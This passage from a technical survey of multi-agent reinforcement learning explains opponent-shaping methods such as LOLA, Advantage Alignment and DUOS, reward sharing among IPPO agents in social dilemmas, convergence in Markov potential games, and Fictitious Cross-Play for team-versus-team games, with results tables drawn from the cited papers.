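In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the second term is zero because nothing the agent does changes the opponent's reason to defect. In the repeated game, the agent can change that reason by responding differently to cooperation and defection. Suppose the LOLA agent now responds with probabilities $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0.5, and the opponent cooperates half the time. The ordinary gradient is −0.48 for each probability. The second term adds $3.84\eta$ to the gradient for $x$ and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for $y$. If $\eta$ is above 0.125, $x$ rises while $y$ falls,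 and the policy moves towards tit-for-tat.

In this example, smaller updates by the opponent make LOLA less effective. LOLA's extra term is proportional to the size of the opponent's step, so an agent that looks only one small step ahead has little reason to influence the opponent.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents against each other in the repeated game. The table shows average returns per round for agents that calculated their gradients exactly. "Naive" learners treat the opponent as fixed, as IPPO does.

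| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Naive and LOLA | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

When the agents estimated gradients from sampled games, two naive learners averaged −1.98 and two LOLA agents averaged −1.17. The naive learners used plain policy gradients, not PPO, but the argument about the direction of the gradient applies to both methods.

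A harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions.

#### Later methods

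LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs and a model of its policy, and it assumes the opponent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, and looks for update rules that remain consistent when both agents anticipate each other. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, stable opponent shaping, which combines LOLA with a more stable look-ahead method that has convergence guarantees.

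One later method, Advantage Alignment, needs only a change to PPO's advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

$$A_1(t) + \beta\gamma\, B_1(t)\, A_2(t)$$

Here $B_1$ is the discounted sum of the first agent's past advantages in the current game, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and +1 for the other player, and $\beta\gamma$ is 1. If $B_1$ is 0.5, the modified advantage is 0.2, so PPO makes the helpful action more likely. If $B_1$ is −0.5, the modified advantage is −0.8, so PPO makes the action less likely. The agent therefore learns to help the other player when the game has gone well for it and not to help when the game has gone badly. The method still needs an estimate of the other player's advantages, which IPPO doesn't have.

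*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS and compares it with several of these methods. DUOS's update rule is a neural network trained in advance to maximise an agent's return over its whole learning period. Two of the other methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, also learn in advance how to influence an opponent over many updates. In the table, 1 is the best score among the methods tested in each game and 0 is the worst.

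| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The naive learner in the Coin Game was a PPO agent. In the other games, the naive learner knew the opponent's policy and followed exact gradients, so it had better information than IPPO would have. It did well only in Chicken, where both players get the worst result if neither gives way. M-FOS and SHAPER usually refused to give way in that game.

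DUOS also shows what can happen when a naive learner meets a more sophisticated one. By the end of training in the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final policy unchanged from the first match, and the naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore won its opponent's cooperation through the way its policy changed from match to match, not through its final policy alone. Against a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

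These results don't carry over easily to larger games. In the Coin Game, the rule DUOS learned was almost the same as a basic policy gradient and did not shape the opponent. Lee and colleagues also left Advantage Alignment and LOQA out of the tournament because their own implementations did not reproduce the published results.

#### Cooperation from a varied pool

Independent learners can also learn to cooperate without a special update rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory of the whole 100-round game and trained them with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. Each agent treated the others as part of its environment. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with randomly chosen responses. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they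 learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed policies or told the agents which opponent they were facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they tested separately with a second learning method. An agent that faces many unknown opponents learns to work out who it is playing and to adapt during the game. Other agents can then exploit this by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating. When two agents try to exploit each other this way, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A varied pool therefore encourages cooperation here, whereas in zero-sum games it mainly keeps agents from forgetting how to beat old strategies.

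### IPPO in social dilemmas

Sequential social dilemmas extend the same conflict to games with many steps and often more than two players. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained IPPO agents in nine of these games, always alongside other agents that were also learning. They varied how much an agent's reward depended on the others' rewards. The table shows average returns for six of the games when agents received only their own rewards, when another agent's reward counted half as much as their own, and when all rewards counted equally.

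| Game | Own reward only | Others count half | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 |

IPPO with individual rewards did worst in all nine games and failed most clearly in Clean Up. Agents in that game earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Guo and colleagues found that at least three agents had to clean before apples would grow, so an agent that starts cleaning alone gets no reward. The independent learners ended with a return of zero.

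A common reward makes the game cooperative, because helping the group and helping oneself become the same thing. But agents then find it harder to tell which of their own actions earned the reward, and they can benefit from others' work without contributing. These drawbacks may explain why the best result in Clean Up came when others' rewards counted half, though returns at that setting varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 340).

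In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and a patch stops regrowing once an agent takes its last apple. Agents that get better at harvesting can therefore eventually hurt everyone. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) shows this in a similar game, where the collective reward of two comparison methods rose quickly early in training and then fell well below its peak as the agents learned to strip the map of apples. Rewards were still fairly equal between agents, so a measure of equality would not have shown the problem.

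Sharing rewards is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere, because an agent cannot normally see how much reward another receives. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each independent PPO agent learn a model of its own reward, use it to estimate the others' rewards, and take those estimates into account in its updates. The best version of this method achieved a higher collective return than plain independent PPO in all three games tested, and in two it matched agents that saw the others' true rewards. However, the agents could see one another's observations and actions during training, which ordinary independent PPO agents cannot.

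Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost no reward, usually because it did the work that earned none. A single total can hide such poor results, so the lowest individual return is worth reporting too.

### Markov potential games

Small independent updates have a real convergence guarantee in Markov potential games, a class that includes games with a shared reward. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define them by the existence of a function $\Phi$, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. If $\pi$ stands for all the agents' policies before agent $i$ makes such a change, and $\pi'$ for all of them afterwards, then in every state $s$

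$$V_s^i(\pi') - V_s^i(\pi) = \Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi)$$

where $V_s^i$ is agent $i$'s value.

Each agent's gradient is therefore also the gradient of the potential with respect to its own policy. When all the agents take a gradient step at once, their combined update is one gradient step on $\Phi$. Small enough steps keep raising $\Phi$ until no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. With exact gradients, the agents need at most a number of updates proportional to $1/h^2$ to reach a point where none of them can gain more than $h$ this way. With gradients estimated from sampled games, the bound is proportional to $1/h^6$, so making $h$ ten times smaller could take a million times as many updates.

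For $n$ agents with at most $d$ actions each, the theorem for exact gradients uses the step size

$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma d}$$

With two agents, two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about one eight-millionth. The theorem covers plain gradient ascent on tables of probabilities, not PPO with neural networks. It guarantees only that some policies during training are close to equilibrium, not necessarily the last ones. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) proves that the last policies also converge eventually for some independent policy gradient methods, even when the agents' policies change the environment's rules.

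The more serious limitation is that the equilibrium may be a bad one. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a potential game with $\Phi = -p - q$, and independent learners climb to the maximum of $\Phi$, which is mutual defection. The potential measures what each agent can gain by acting alone, so it can rise while every agent's return falls.

A game can also fail to be a Markov potential game even when each of its states, taken alone, is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. One player earns 2 per step in the first state, and the other earns 2 per step in the second. The current actions never affect the immediate reward, so each state alone is trivially a potential game. But the game stays in its current state if the players choose the same action and switches if they choose different ones. In either state, one player wants to match and the other to differ,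 so the whole game works like matching pennies and has no potential.

### Team against team

In a contest between two teams, each agent learns alongside teammates who share its reward and opponents who receive the opposite reward. Independent learning can fail in two ways. Teammates may be unable to coordinate a change of strategy that would help them. If they do coordinate, the two teams may cycle through strategies, as two individual opponents can.

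Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each player chooses 0 or 1. A team plays rock if both choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ. If everyone chooses 1, both teams play scissors. A player who switches alone turns its team's move into paper, which loses to scissors. The team wins only if both teammates switch to 0, which makes its move rock.

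Xu and colleagues call this a local equilibrium, because no single player can gain by changing its policy. In a global equilibrium, no team can gain even if all its members change together. Exploitability between teams has to account for these joint changes, because it would be zero at the local equilibrium if it counted only changes by single players.

A short calculation shows why self-play ends up there. Suppose all four players choose 1 with the same probability $u$. For each of them, choosing 1 then earns more than choosing 0 by

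$$1 - 3u(1-u)$$

This is always at least 0.25, so from any such starting point every player's gradient points towards always choosing 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, smaller steps only delay the result.

Even a team that avoids this trap has difficulty randomising. To play rock, paper and scissors equally often, teammates with probabilities $u$ and $v$ of choosing 1 would need $u + v = 1$ and $uv = 1/3$, which is impossible because two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 1/4. If the teammates randomise separately, the best they can guarantee is an average loss of about 0.155 per round. The other team has the same problem, so there is no single value that both sides can guarantee. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) notes that two-team zero-sum games generally lack such a value. Teammates can solve this problem by using a shared random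 signal to choose a joint policy before each game.

#### Fictitious Cross-Play

In Xu and colleagues' tests of the team game, self-play got stuck at scissors, both when agents faced only their current opponents and when they also faced past ones. PSRO escaped and slowly circled in towards the global equilibrium, but it also got stuck when each new policy started from the previous one instead of from scratch.

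Xu and colleagues also study a game with $N$ players per team and prove that a broad family of self-play methods, including multiplicative weights, usually misses the game's global equilibrium. The probability of failure from a random start approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows. They prove that learning against a frozen opposing team, which leaves a purely cooperative problem, succeeds from more starting points.

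Fictitious Cross-Play uses this fact by training two sets of policies:

- The main policy plays itself in 20% of games. In the rest it plays its own past versions and the counter policies.
- Each counter policy trains against frozen past versions of the main policy, starting from scratch or from an early stage of training. Its purpose is to find joint strategies that the main policy has missed.

For larger games, Xu and colleagues trained all the policies with MAPPO. In a grid battle between two teams of three, they compared Fictitious Cross-Play with other ways of choosing opponents. The table shows averages over three seeds. The exploitability estimates come from trained attackers, so the true figures could be higher.

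| Training method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1627 |
| PSRO with Nash weights | 22.54 | 1544 |
| Fictitious Cross-Play | 10.62 | 1832 |

The self-play agents stayed at the edge of the map and defended. This is a local equilibrium much like the one in the team game, because an agent that advanced alone would face three opponents. Agents trained with Fictitious Cross-Play waited for a chance and attacked together. In 11-a-side simulated football, the method won over 94% of games against two fixed opponents, the strongest built-in AI and an agent that had learned partly by imitation. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play*, later extended the method and again reported the lowest exploitability in small games.

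#### How hard the problem is

*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) finds that when teammates have different roles, Team PSRO, a version of PSRO for teams, can get stuck in a poor equilibrium because the joint policies it builds cannot represent everything the team could do.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any simple learning rule will always work. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete. That is as hard as finding one in a general mixed-motive game, for which no fast algorithm is known. With one player on each side, an equilibrium can be found efficiently. The proof concerns ordinary Nash equilibria, in which no single player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the problem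 is hard even without requiring a global equilibrium.

The result applies to the hardest games and to approximations that become more precise as the games grow. It does not rule out strong play in particular games, such as OpenAI Five's play in Dota 2. But we cannot tell from OpenAI Five's record against human teams whether a coordinated change of strategy could beat it.
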